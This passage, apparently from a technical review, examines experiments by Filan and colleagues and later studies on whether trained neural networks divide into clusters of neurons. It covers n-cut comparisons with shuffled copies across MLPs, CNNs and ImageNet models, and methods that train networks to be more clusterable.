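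The amount of training can't explain this difference. With batches of 128 images, the memorizing networks received about 2,400 weight updates before pruning, while the networks trained for 1,000 epochs received about 469,000. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorization and does not arise automatically from training. But the experiments don't show which aspect of learning matters. When labels are unlearnable, updates from different images probably largely cancel out, so the weights may never move far in any consistent direction.

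A network can also learn its task without becoming more clusterable than its shuffled copies. The ten MLPs that the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 in 2020 without dropout classified 65% of their training images correctly, far above chance. But the detailed results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* show that before pruning, all ten had worse clustering scores than every one of their 320 shuffled copies.

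### Differences between the 2020 and 2021 results

The 2020 version, which used four clusters, describes the same three experiments but reports less clear results. After 1,000 epochs on unlearnable data, one of the ten pruned networks without dropout and three of the ten with dropout scored better than all 320 shuffled copies. If the weights were arranged at random, the chance of exactly three such networks out of ten would be about four in a million. The researchers called this experiment "somewhat ambiguous". In the 2021 version of the experiment, which used twelve clusters, no network scored better than all of its copies.

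The two versions also differ on memorizing networks before pruning. In the 2020 version, these networks had an average n-cut of 2.46, slightly above the range of 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks, so memorization had not made them more clusterable in absolute terms. In the 2021 version, their average of 10.09 was below the untrained range. Both versions report the same main result, that after pruning, all ten memorizing networks trained without dropout had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies.

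The memorization results with dropout are harder to interpret. In 2020 the average training accuracy was 11%, about what a network would get by always guessing the most common label, yet three of the ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. In 2021 the average accuracy was 21%, and six were. Filan writes that some of these networks memorized the data and appear to be relatively clusterable. An average of 21% is consistent with only about one network memorizing everything, or with several memorizing a little.

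The accuracy figures may understate what the networks learned. On MNIST, networks trained with dropout had a lower accuracy on the training images (96.7%) than on the test images (97.9%), which suggests that the software measured training accuracy while dropout was switching neurons off. A network could then have memorized many labels and still had a low measured accuracy. Measuring each network's accuracy again with dropout off, and comparing it with the network's n-cut, would show whether the clusterable networks were the ones that had learned.

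### Clusters without meaningful subtasks

Networks that memorized randomly labeled noise images had n-cuts 4.5% below those of their shuffled copies, compared with 3.3% for networks that learned to recognize digits. Noise images contain no strokes or shapes, and their labels follow no rule, so the memorizing networks had no meaningful subtasks to divide among their neurons, such as detecting a loop that several digits share. A pruned MLP can therefore have a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies even when its data contains no meaningful subtasks.

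With MNIST, the gap could arise because the images' blank borders give the input neurons uneven strengths, which a layer shuffle evens out. Noise images have no blank borders, so the memorizing networks' gap must have another source. Perhaps different groups of neurons store the labels of different images. This division of work would be arbitrary, and an analyst who knew it would learn little about how the network treats a new image. Uneven strengths among the hidden neurons could also produce the gap without any groups.

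### Two pictures side by side

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they made "halves" images by squeezing two pictures from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST to half their width and placing them side by side. In the "same" version, both pictures belong to the same class, which is the label. In the "diff" version, the two classes are random and the label is their sum modulo 10, so a 7 next to an 8 has the label 5. For Fashion-MNIST, the sum uses the dataset's class numbers.

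In the diff version, neurons that identify the left picture don't need information about the right one until the network adds the two classes. In the same version, either picture is enough to determine the label. The researchers therefore predicted that diff networks would be more clusterable.

Even an ideal diff network could not separate completely. Hod and colleagues describe one way for an MLP to do the addition. Ten neurons represent the left digit and ten the right, and on each side the neuron matching the digit has a value of 1 and the others 0. The next layer can have 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. Each has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 from its two digits, so its inputs and bias sum to 1 if both digits are present and at most 0 otherwise. A single weight connects it to the correct output. All 100 neurons depend on both pictures, so only the layers before them can be separate.

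The table gives average n-cuts for five networks per condition, with the number that scored better than all 50 copies in brackets.

| Halves task | Before pruning: trained / shuffled | After pruning: trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 10.04 / 10.10 (2) | 8.92 / 9.04 (3) |
| Digits, diff | 9.87 / 10.31 (5) | 8.46 / 9.18 (5) |
| Clothing, same | 9.78 / 9.92 (4) | 8.45 / 8.80 (4) |
| Clothing, diff | 9.88 / 10.25 (5) | 8.64 / 9.05 (5) |

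The prediction held for relative clusterability. All 20 scores for diff networks were below those of all their copies, as were 13 of the 20 for same networks. After pruning, the gap was about six times as large in the diff version for digits (0.72 compared with 0.11), but only slightly larger for clothing (0.41 compared with 0.35). Absolute clusterability didn't follow the prediction consistently, because the diff networks had lower n-cuts for digits but higher ones for clothing.

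A rough estimate shows how large these effects are. Dividing an MLP into early and late layers, and then dividing each half at random, gives an n-cut of about 10.4 with twelve clusters. Suppose the network also consisted of two unconnected lanes, one for each picture. The algorithm could then separate the early and late layers of each lane, which gives four groups with a combined n-cut of 0.8. Splitting each group at random into three clusters gives

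$$12 - 4 + 0.8 = 8.8 .$$

Complete separation would therefore lower the n-cut by about 1.6. The unpruned diff networks for digits had n-cuts 0.44 lower than those of their shuffled copies, about a quarter of that reduction.

Difficulty is a possible confound, because the network usually has to identify both pictures to get a sum right, which makes the diff tasks harder. After pruning, accuracy on digits was 94% for diff and 99.5% for same, and on clothing 72% and 95%. Harder tasks may need more weights in particular places, which would widen the gap whether or not the task is divisible. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since clothing sums were much harder than digit sums and produced a smaller gap. A useful control would superimpose the two pictures instead of placing them side by side. The network would still have to add two classes, but the pictures would no longer have separate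 input neurons.

Hod and colleagues checked whether the clusters match the two pictures. They trained MLPs on the digit sums, clustered the neurons, and computed the correlation between each neuron in the first hidden layer and each pixel across the test images. They then averaged these correlations over each cluster, first flipping the signs of some neurons so that neurons responding to the same pixels in opposite ways would not cancel out. In almost all the resulting images, the correlations were stronger in one half of the input than in the other. The difference was smaller for random groups of the same size.

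This is the most direct evidence that clusters can follow known parts of a task, but it covers only the first hidden layer, where neurons connect directly to the pixels. Clustering by weights groups neurons that draw on the same pixels, so it would find these groups if individual neurons specialized in one picture. It is not known whether the separation continues in deeper layers.

### Stacked pictures for convolutional networks

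The halves images don't suit a CNN, because it slides the same filters over both pictures. Filan and colleagues therefore put the two pictures in separate input channels, like the color channels of a photograph, and called these "stack" images. They labeled them by the same two rules as before and trained the small CNN from their other experiments, again with five networks per condition.

| Stack task | Before pruning: trained / shuffled | After pruning: trained / shuffled |
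|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 10.70 / 10.68 (0) | 10.35 / 9.97 (0) |
| Digits, diff | 10.55 / 10.58 (1) | 10.23 / 10.02 (0) |
| Clothing, same | 10.70 / 10.70 (0) | 10.33 / 10.11 (0) |
| Clothing, diff | 10.52 / 10.57 (3) | 9.95 / 9.99 (0) |

The diff networks had lower n-cuts than the same networks in all four comparisons, and their n-cuts were also lower relative to those of their shuffled copies. But the differences were small. Only 4 of the 20 diff networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, and all four were unpruned. The pruned networks for digit sums had higher n-cuts than their shuffled copies on average.

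This is surprising because the weight graph of a CNN leaves out the final fully connected layers, where the network could add the two classes, so the convolutional layers could in principle separate completely. Two unconnected halves, each divided at random into six clusters, would have an n-cut of 10, compared with 11 for a random division of a network without parts. The n-cuts of the unpruned diff networks were only about 0.04 below those of their shuffled copies, so they show almost none of the possible separation. This may be because both pictures contain the same kinds of strokes or clothing. A filter for such shapes could be useful for both pictures, and a channel that responds to both connects the two halves.

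### Computing 512 polynomials

Another task replaced images with arithmetic. The network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It had to compute every polynomial that can be made by adding terms from this list:

$$1,\; x,\; y,\; x^2,\; y^2,\; xy,\; x^2y,\; xy^2,\; x^2y^2 .$$

Each of the nine terms is either present or absent, which gives $2^9 = 512$ polynomials, with one output for each. Each term appears in 256 of them, so a network could compute each term once and reuse it. It could also build some terms from others, for example by multiplying $x^2$ and $y^2$. Filan and colleagues expected a network to compute the terms somewhat independently and combine them at the output.

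The results fit this expectation. As the comparison with weight penalties showed, all five networks trained without a penalty had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. After pruning, they were 14% lower, compared with 8% for the digit sums.

However, the researchers didn't train networks on a comparable task without separable terms, and other features of this task could widen the gap. The term $x^2y^2$ has an average square of 9, compared with 1 for $x$ or $xy$. Outputs that include it generally take larger values and probably need stronger connections, and shuffling a layer would even out these differences. Each polynomial also has nine others that differ from it by a single term, so many outputs are nearly alike and probably have similar incoming weights. Near-copies of a neuron can lower the n-cut relative to a shuffle even if the network doesn't divide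 the task among clusters. Counting how many terms each cluster computes would test the intended explanation more directly than the n-cut does.

### Mixing two datasets

A network might also divide because it has to handle two kinds of input. To test this, Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with LINES, their own dataset of images of white vertical lines on a black background, labeled with the number of lines. In one mixture, images for all ten labels came from both datasets. In the other, images for labels 0 to 4 came from LINES and images for labels 5 to 9 came from MNIST. If separate regions of the network handled the two kinds of image, a network trained on a mixture should have a lower n-cut than one trained on either dataset alone.

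| Training data (pruned MLPs) | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| LINES | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Mixture, shared labels | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Mixture, separate labels | 8.26 | 7.78 |

The prediction failed, because both mixtures scored between the two original datasets. Filan and colleagues caution that LINES is very artificial. With dropout, the networks correctly classified 91% of its training images but only 30% of its test images.

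The 2020 version included mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and some of those results support the prediction. With four clusters and no dropout, networks scored 2.00 on MNIST and 2.06 on CIFAR-10, but 1.82 on a mixture with shared labels and 1.59 on one with separate labels. With dropout, networks also scored lower on both mixtures than on the original datasets. The researchers drew no conclusion from the conflicting results, although they thought this pair might be more representative of natural data than LINES. The later version left these mixtures out, so its negative result is based on a single pair of datasets. Neither version compares networks trained on the mixtures with shuffled copies of those networks, so the experiment doesn't measure relative clusterability.

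### What predicts the gap?

The gaps are directly comparable across tasks because all of these networks were pruned MLPs trained without dropout or a weight penalty.

| Task | N-cut below shuffled copies |
|---|---|
| Digit halves, same | 1.3% |
| MNIST | 3.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.8% |
| Clothing halves, same | 4.0% |
| Memorized noise | 4.5% |
| Clothing halves, diff | 4.5% |
| Digit halves, diff | 7.9% |
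| 512 polynomials | 13.9% |

The two largest gaps are for tasks designed to have separable parts, which supports the original idea. But the gap for clothing sums, which have the same two-part structure as digit sums, is no larger than the gap for memorized noise. Filan concludes in the dissertation that the results on which datasets induce clusterability are "not predicted by any simple theory".

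Whether the parts of a task have separate inputs may matter. The two pictures in a halves image occupy different pixels, while the datasets in a mixture share all 784 inputs. The first layer, which receives these inputs, contains half of an MLP's weights. *Neural Sculpting* used Boolean functions with two subfunctions and varied how many inputs the subfunctions shared. Its method recovered the correct groups of inputs less often as the number of shared inputs increased.

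The same study found that ordinary training does not always separate a network's weights by task, even when the tasks use separate inputs. In its simplest test, two outputs depended only on one pair of inputs and two others only on another pair. The researchers measured the connection between each input and output by multiplying the absolute weights along every path between them and adding up the products. Connections between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the others in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, even though those networks computed the function perfectly.

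When the researchers repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained, stopping only when any further removal would reduce accuracy, the unrelated paths became significantly weaker in the deeper networks as well. When they pruned both neurons and connections in MLPs that had to classify two MNIST digits, 33 of 36 networks separated completely into two modules. This task is easier to divide than the digit sums, because each digit has its own ten outputs and the network never has to combine them. The researchers also pruned as much as they could without reducing accuracy, instead of stopping at 90%. Some of the connections between clusters in the halves networks may therefore be unnecessary for the task.

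Later work has found separate parts in networks with other methods. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used pruning to look for subnetworks that perform one step of a larger task. In both vision and language models, they often found subnetworks that they could remove while the others kept working. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate subspaces (sets of directions in the space of a layer's activations) in vision models, language models and recurrent networks trained on several tasks. They often found clear separation between subspaces where individual neurons showed none. A direction can combine many neurons, so two computations can use separate subspaces even if they share every neuron. Spectral clustering of a weight graph assigns each neuron to exactly one cluster, so it could miss this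 kind of separation even when a task divides perfectly.

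## Convolutional networks from MNIST to ImageNet

The small CNNs clustered no better when trained on ordinary digits than on stacked pictures. Filan and colleagues trained them on MNIST for 10 epochs, then for 10 more with pruning, and the networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly. Without dropout or a weight penalty, the CNNs had practically the same n-cut as their shuffled copies before pruning and a higher n-cut afterwards. MLPs trained on the same digits had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies both before and after pruning.

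A deeper CNN, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with five networks per condition, gave more extreme results in both directions.

| Networks | Untrained | Trained | Shuffled copies | Trained compared with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 10.90 to 10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0.2% higher |
| Small CNN, MNIST, pruned | 10.90 to 10.95 | 10.46 | 10.03 | 4% higher |
| VGG, no dropout or penalty | 8.45 to 8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 114% higher |
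| VGG, dropout, pruned | 8.45 to 8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 21% lower |
| VGG, dropout and L2, pruned | 8.45 to 8.63 | 6.14 | 7.99 | 23% lower |

### Why pruning did not help the small CNNs

Pruning removes individual weights, but each edge in a CNN's graph combines the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel and disappears only if all nine are zero. If pruning set 90% of the weights to zero at random, $0.9^9$, or about 39%, of the edges would disappear and 61% would remain. An MLP pruned to the same level keeps 10%. In practice, small weights probably tend to occur in the same kernel, so more edges would disappear than estimated here. Even so, pruning removes a much smaller share of the edges from a CNN's graph than from an MLP's, which is consistent with the small drop from 10.69 to 10.46.

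This doesn't explain why the shuffled copies improved more than the trained networks. Uneven channel strengths could explain it, as in the MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, but Filan and colleagues did not test this. Suppose the weight of each edge between two layers is the product of one number for the sending channel and one for the receiving channel, so that strengths are uneven but there are no groups. The normalized Laplacian of such a graph has one eigenvalue of 0 and one of 2, and the rest are 1. Since the n-cut of a division into $k$ clusters is at least the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, any division into 12 clusters has an n-cut of at least 11.

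Shuffling the edges breaks the product pattern, so the shuffled copies can score below 11 even though the original could not. Pruning that removes most of the weights from some channels and few from others moves a network toward the product pattern and makes it look worse than its copies.

### How depth lowers the n-cut

Untrained VGG networks score about 8.5, while untrained small CNNs score about 10.9. This difference must come from the architecture, and most of it seems to come from depth.

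The earlier estimate for MLPs, in which the algorithm first separates early layers from late ones, extends to more groups. Suppose it first divides a network into $g$ groups of neighboring layers, then divides those groups at random until there are $k$ clusters. The n-cut is then

$$k - g + \text{n-cut of the } g \text{ groups}.$$

Splitting the network by depth into $g$ groups lowers the n-cut as long as the groups together lose less than $g - 1$. The small CNN has only three layers of channels, connected by two sets of edges. If both sets have the same total weight, separating one outer layer from the other two gives a loss of $1 + \tfrac13$. This exceeds the limit of 1 for two groups, so the split does not lower the n-cut. Leaving the layers together gives an n-cut of 11, close to the measured 10.90 to 10.95.

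VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and 12 sets of edges. Again assuming equal totals, a good first division has six groups, five of them pairs of neighboring layers and one a set of three in the middle. Each of the three inner pairs loses half of its edge weight to other groups. The two pairs at the ends and the set of three each lose a third. The n-cut of the six groups is therefore $3 \times \tfrac12 + 3 \times \tfrac13 = 2.5$, and for 12 clusters the estimate is

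$$12 - 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 .$$

This estimate is within the measured range of 8.45 to 8.63. The later layers of a VGG have more channels and more total weight, but accounting for this under common initialization schemes raises the estimate by only 0.1 to 0.2.

A deep network can have a low n-cut just because it is a long chain of layers, and its clusters may be successive stretches of that chain. A layer shuffle controls for this, because a division along layer boundaries has the same n-cut in the trained network and in all its shuffled copies. Differences in raw n-cut between architectures mostly reflect differences in depth.

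### VGG-16 on CIFAR-10

The VGG networks trained for 200 epochs before pruning and then 50 epochs with it. Random rotations, shifts and mirroring added variety to the training images. Pruning did not visibly reduce test accuracy, which was between 86% and 90% without pruning and between 88% and 91% with it.

With dropout and pruning, all five networks had a lower n-cut than all of their 50 shuffled copies. The average gap was 21%, about twice the gap for pruned MLPs trained with dropout. The chance that a connection leads out of its cluster was 53% in the trained networks and 67% in the copies. Depth alone can't produce this gap, but uneven channel strengths might contribute to it.

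Adding an L2 penalty to dropout, as the original recipe for this network does, widened the average gap slightly, but only four of the five networks scored better than all their shuffled copies. Because the average gap was so large, the fifth network or some of its copies must have differed considerably from the rest. A single network of this type is therefore not a reliable guide to the architecture, which matters for the ImageNet results.

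Filan reports that the VGG networks were typically not more clusterable than their shuffled copies under the other conditions, including dropout without pruning. He notes that dropout is standard for such networks but pruning is not. Training can therefore make a VGG more clusterable than its shuffled copies, but an ordinary VGG trained on CIFAR-10 probably would not be.

The networks trained without dropout or a penalty failed the comparison with their shuffled copies, with an n-cut more than twice as high. The copies' score of 3.82 is far too low for depth to explain, so they had probably broken into fragments, as in the networks trained with an L1 penalty, although here no penalty was pushing weights toward zero.

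Batch normalization may be another source of a few dominant edges, though this too is a conjecture. Because the graph divides a channel's incoming weights by the spread of its values, a channel that hardly varies from image to image gets enormous incoming edges, unless the learned factor $\gamma$ is equally small. In a layer with 512 channels on each side, one such channel has 512 enormous edges. In the trained network they all meet at that channel, so they can help form at most one cluster. Shuffling scatters them across the layer, with an average of one per channel, so most form small fragments.

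If this is what happened, the shuffled copies score low largely because the weights were shuffled after the batch normalization factors were applied. Shuffling first and then applying each channel's own factor would keep the enormous edges together in the copies too.

### Six networks trained on ImageNet

For the largest networks, Filan and colleagues used ImageNet-trained weights from a public software package. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are plain chains of 13 and 16 convolutional layers. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 add skip connections, and Inception-V3 splits many of its layers into parallel branches. The researchers again used 12 clusters, with 100 k-means starts and 100 shuffled copies per network.

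All six networks passed, with p-values of 0.01 or 0.02, so at most one of each network's 100 shuffled copies had an n-cut as low as the trained network's. If the weights of all six networks were arranged at random, the chance of getting six p-values this low would be less than one in ten billion.

It is a little surprising that the two ImageNet VGGs passed, because the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 passed only with both dropout and pruning. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a network of the same size has fewer spare channels. Mehta and colleagues found that CNNs trained with an L2 penalty had fewer inactive filters when there were more classes, and channels that hardly respond are most likely to distort the graph. Another possible reason is that the original VGG design has no batch normalization, which can inflate a channel's edge weights by dividing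 them by a small standard deviation. Training the CIFAR-10 version without batch normalization would help separate these explanations.

Filan and colleagues tested only one trained network for each ImageNet architecture, so the p-values apply to six particular sets of weights. The shuffles do not show how much the n-cut would vary between training runs of the same architecture. ResNet-18's n-cut was 7% below that of its shuffled copies and ResNet-34's was only 0.9% below, but one network of each is too few to tell whether the difference comes from depth, training details or chance.

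ResNet-34's n-cut was 57 standard deviations below that of its shuffled copies, but the difference was only 0.057. The chance that a connection leads out of its cluster was 52.7% in the trained network and 53.1% in the copies, so training accounts for about half a percentage point of edge weight. ResNet-18 was only about 2 standard deviations below its copies, but the chances were 65.8% and 70.9%, a difference of five points.

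The copies of ResNet-34 had a standard deviation of only 0.001, more likely because the algorithm divided nearly every copy along layer boundaries than because random fluctuations average out in large graphs. The only variation would then come from a few stray channels. ResNet-18 is also large, yet its copies had a standard deviation of 0.28.

The same division would have had the same n-cut in the trained network, so a slightly better division of that network must exist. Moving a few channels across a boundary might be enough to lower the n-cut by 0.057. In that case, the difference would be 57 standard deviations because the shuffled copies vary so little, and the clusters would still be mostly blocks of consecutive layers. Listing the layers in each cluster would show whether this is true.

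Later papers describe large networks in opposite terms. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, call image classifiers up to the size of ImageNet models "often highly clusterable". Golechha (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, found pretrained models "highly unclusterable" and therefore trained models to form clusters that do not interact. Both descriptions can be fair because the standards differ. ResNet-34 divides more cleanly than all of its shuffled copies, yet more than half of a typical cluster's edge weight connects to other clusters. Studying each cluster on its own would require a far lower proportion, regardless of the p-value.

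### Parallel branches

Inception networks contain blocks in which several branches process the same input before the network joins their outputs. No weights connect the channels of one branch to those of another inside the block. Filan and colleagues remark that Inception-V3 has a modular architecture, which gives it an advantage in absolute clusterability before training.

A simplified block shows how large the advantage can be. It has two layers of channels, and the total edge weight is the same entering the block, between its layers and leaving it. Without branches, half of the two layers' edge weight is internal. Dividing the channels at random into four clusters reduces the internal share to one eighth per cluster, so the four clusters contribute 3.5 to the n-cut. If the block instead consists of four equal branches and each branch is one cluster, half of each cluster's edge weight is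 internal and the four contribute 2.0. The branches therefore lower the n-cut by 1.5 even when the weights are completely random.

The shuffle test isolates the effect of training on an Inception network only if edges are shuffled within the filters of their own branch. Every shuffled copy then has the same branches as the original, so the branches give the original no advantage. If edges could also move into the empty spaces between branches, the copies would lose the branches, and almost any Inception network would pass the test, trained or not.

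But it can also hide an effect of training. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) examined InceptionV1, an earlier member of the family, and found that related features tend to gather in the same branch. In one layer, a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons contained all 30 of the features that respond to curves. The researchers put the probability of this happening by chance below one in $10^{20}$. In the previous layer, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contained all nine detectors that distinguish color from black and white.

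If spectral clustering returned these Inception branches as clusters, it would have found groups of neurons with distinct roles. But shuffled copies that keep the branches separate would have nearly the same n-cut, because the separation comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on what the neurons have specialized to respond to. An Inception network can therefore be highly specialized even if its n-cut is close to that of its shuffled copies.

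Voss and colleagues suspected that branches only make clearer a division that would exist without them. They took models whose first two convolutional layers have no branches and applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between those layers, to find the main patterns of connection between their neurons. In models trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the strongest pattern separated neurons that respond to color from those that respond to black and white. Spectral clustering uses the same kind of information, so this is independent evidence that weights alone can reveal a meaningful grouping. However, the analysis covers only the first two layers, and the researchers did not compare the pattern with shuffled weights.

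### Skip connections

A ResNet consists of blocks whose output is added to their input. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, writes a block without a skip connection as $f(x)$ and one with it as $f(x) + x$. If the block changes the number of channels, a small learned convolution can give the added $x$ the same number of channels as $f(x)$. Otherwise, the path of the added $x$ has no weights, so it has no obvious place in a graph whose edges come from weights.

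Hod and colleagues treat each use of a channel by a different layer as a separate neuron. Researchers who build graphs of networks as input for a second network include skip connections explicitly. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) represents a skip connection by an edge with a fixed weight of 1, because the connection ties the order of the channels before a block to their order after it, even though it has no parameters. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) also joins the channels before and after the block, using one unweighted edge for each channel.

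Giving a skip connection a fixed edge weight of 1 would have little effect on spectral clustering. In a layer with 64 channels and 3×3 filters, a common initialization scheme gives each channel edges with a total weight of about 27 on each side. The skip connection's edge would make up only about 2% of the channel's degree, although the connection passes on the channel's entire signal. Its weight would also stay at 1 if all the learned weights doubled, so the n-cut would no longer be independent of the overall size of the weights.

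The graph could also merge a channel before and after a block into a single node, since the addition keeps them aligned. Take three blocks in a row, each with one hidden layer, and give all six sets of edges the same total weight. If the graph ignores the skip connections, it is a chain of seven layers. The algorithm can divide the chain by depth into groups of two, three and two layers, each of which loses a third of its edge weight, so 12 clusters have an n-cut of about $12 - 3 + 1 = 10$. If the graph merges the channels, every hidden layer connects to the same set of nodes, so dividing by depth cuts a larger share of the edge weight and the n-cut rises to about 11. The choice of graph changes the score by 1.0 in this example, while training lowered the score of ResNet-34 by 0.057 relative to its copies.

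Voss and colleagues give a reason to take the merged version seriously. They argue that blocks can behave to some extent like parallel branches instead of consecutive steps, because each block adds its result to a running total. In very deep ResNets such as ResNet-152, they typically saw blocks specialize, and they suggest that a layer's exact position matters less there. In a graph that joins only neighboring layers, clusters of consecutive blocks score well from the start, whether or not those blocks work together.

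The shuffle test is fair under any of these choices, as long as the researchers draw the trained network and its shuffled copies the same way and leave the fixed skip edges in place. But each choice tests a different claim. Without skip edges, a low score relative to the copies means the learned weights group channels in neighboring layers. With merged channels, it means several blocks read from and write to the same subset of channels, which is closer to what separate parts of a ResNet would look like if its blocks work in parallel.

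## Training networks to be more clusterable

In the experiments described so far, any clusters in the weights were a side effect of training for some other goal. Filan and colleagues also tried to produce clusters deliberately, by adding a penalty to the training loss or by initializing the network with clustered weights. Later researchers trained image and language models to split along boundaries chosen in advance, and tested whether the resulting clusters perform different functions.

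### A penalty on eigenvalues

The n-cut is awkward to train on because it depends on the clusters that k-means finds, and a tiny change in the weights can move a neuron from one cluster to another. Filan and colleagues instead penalized the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which change smoothly with the weights.

A small second eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ guarantees that the network has a good division into two clusters. This is the converse of the earlier result that no such division can have an n-cut below $\lambda_2$, and it follows from the Cheeger inequalities. Consider every cluster with at most half of the network's volume, and let $\varphi$ be the smallest share of edge weight that any of them loses to the rest of the network. Then

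$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \;\le\; \varphi \;\le\; \sqrt{2\lambda_2} .$$

The upper limit comes from sorting the neurons by their values in the second eigenvector and trying a cut at every point in the sorted list. If $\lambda_2$ is small, strongly connected neurons have similar values and so are close together in the list, which means that a typical cut severs little weight. In at least one of the cuts, the side with less volume must lose a share of at most $\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$. The other side loses no larger a share because it has at least as much volume, so the two shares add up to an n-cut of at most $2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$.

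The guarantee is loose. In the toy network, $\lambda_2$ is 0.18, which guarantees a cluster that loses at most 60% of its edge weight, but each lane loses only 9%. Lee, Gharan and Trevisan proved a similar result for more clusters in 2014. If the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the network contains $k$ separate groups that each lose only a small share of their edge weight, although the guarantee weakens as $k$ grows.

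To train on an eigenvalue $\lambda$, one needs to know how it responds to each weight. Let $f$ be its eigenvector, scaled so that $\sum_i d_i f_i^2 = 1$. If no other eigenvalue equals $\lambda$, then strengthening the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$ changes $\lambda$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (f_i - f_j)^2 - \lambda\,(f_i^2 + f_j^2) .$$

The first term is large for edges between neurons with very different values, and such neurons usually belong to different clusters. The second term reflects the growth in the two neurons' degrees. Multiplying the rate by the sign of the network's weight gives the gradient for that weight, which can be used in training. In the toy network, the rate is 0.41 for a connection between the lanes and −0.04 for one within a lane, so gradient descent would weaken connections between the lanes about ten times as fast as it strengthened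 those within them.

The gradient formula in the appendix of Filan and colleagues' paper counts only half of a weight's effect on the degrees, apparently by mistake. Multiplying all weights by the same factor leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so the gradient should be zero in that direction, but the one given by the formula isn't. In the toy network, the formula would still move every weight in the right direction.

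Computing eigenvalues at every training step was slow, largely because of a coding problem that the researchers noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. So they tested the penalty on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without it. After each step, they also rescaled the weights of every hidden neuron to a fixed size, because otherwise the penalty could fall without any real change in the network.

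| Small MLPs | N-cut | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut by 1.1 and that of their shuffled copies by 1.9, so the networks became more clusterable in absolute terms but less clusterable relative to the copies. A likely reason is that weakening the connections between groups also makes the weights more uneven, which lowers the copies' n-cuts too.

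The scores may also have hidden some of the penalty's effect, because the penalty rewards a division into at most four groups, but the researchers scored the networks with twelve clusters. Four completely separate groups, each split at random into three, would still have an n-cut of about 8. Scoring the networks with four clusters would have tested the penalty more directly.

After pruning, the penalized networks had a lower n-cut, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies. The penalty reduced their n-cut by 1.6 and that of their copies by 1.1, so about 30% of the improvement came from the arrangement of the weights. The error rate rose by more than half, from 6.6% to 10.4%, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. The results also don't show what kind of division the penalty produced. It rewards splitting a network into parallel lanes, but also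 separating early layers cleanly from late ones or nearly detaching a few neurons.

### Clusterable initialization

The second method changes only the starting weights. After an ordinary random initialization, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random. They multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by a factor $\beta$ below 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by

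$$1 + (1-\beta)(c-1) .$$

The MLP experiments used ten tags and $\beta = 0.6$, so cross-tag weights were multiplied by 0.6 and same-tag weights by 4.6. About one pair of neurons in ten shares a tag, so the average factor is $0.1 \times 4.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1$, and the mean absolute weight stays the same. Training then proceeded as usual, with no further pressure to keep the groups apart.

| MLPs | Ordinary start: trained / shuffled | Clusterable start: trained / shuffled |
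|---|---|---|
| MNIST, before pruning | 10.02 / 10.17 | 8.72 / 10.07 |
| MNIST, pruned | 8.88 / 9.18 | 5.75 / 9.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, before pruning | 9.88 / 10.08 | 8.75 / 10.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.69 / 9.03 | 6.27 / 9.07 |

All 20 scores for networks initialized to be clusterable were below those of all 50 shuffled copies, and test accuracy was practically unchanged. On MNIST, the pruned networks with this initialization scored 38% lower than their copies, compared with 3% lower with ordinary initialization and 10% lower with dropout. A connection had a 48% chance of leading out of its cluster, compared with 77% in the copies.

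Much of this gap existed before training. Treating each tag as a cluster, and the untagged inputs and outputs as two more, gives the untrained network an n-cut of about 8.6 if all five weight matrices have the same total weight. The trained networks scored 8.72 and 8.75 before pruning, so training seems to have left the built-in groups mostly unchanged.

Pruning then removes mostly connections between these groups, because most of the smallest weights connect neurons with different tags. If one pruned 90% of the weights between two hidden layers right after initialization, about 87% of the remaining connections would join neurons with the same tag, assuming the original weights were uniformly distributed. Because the tags are random, these groups are initially unrelated to the task.

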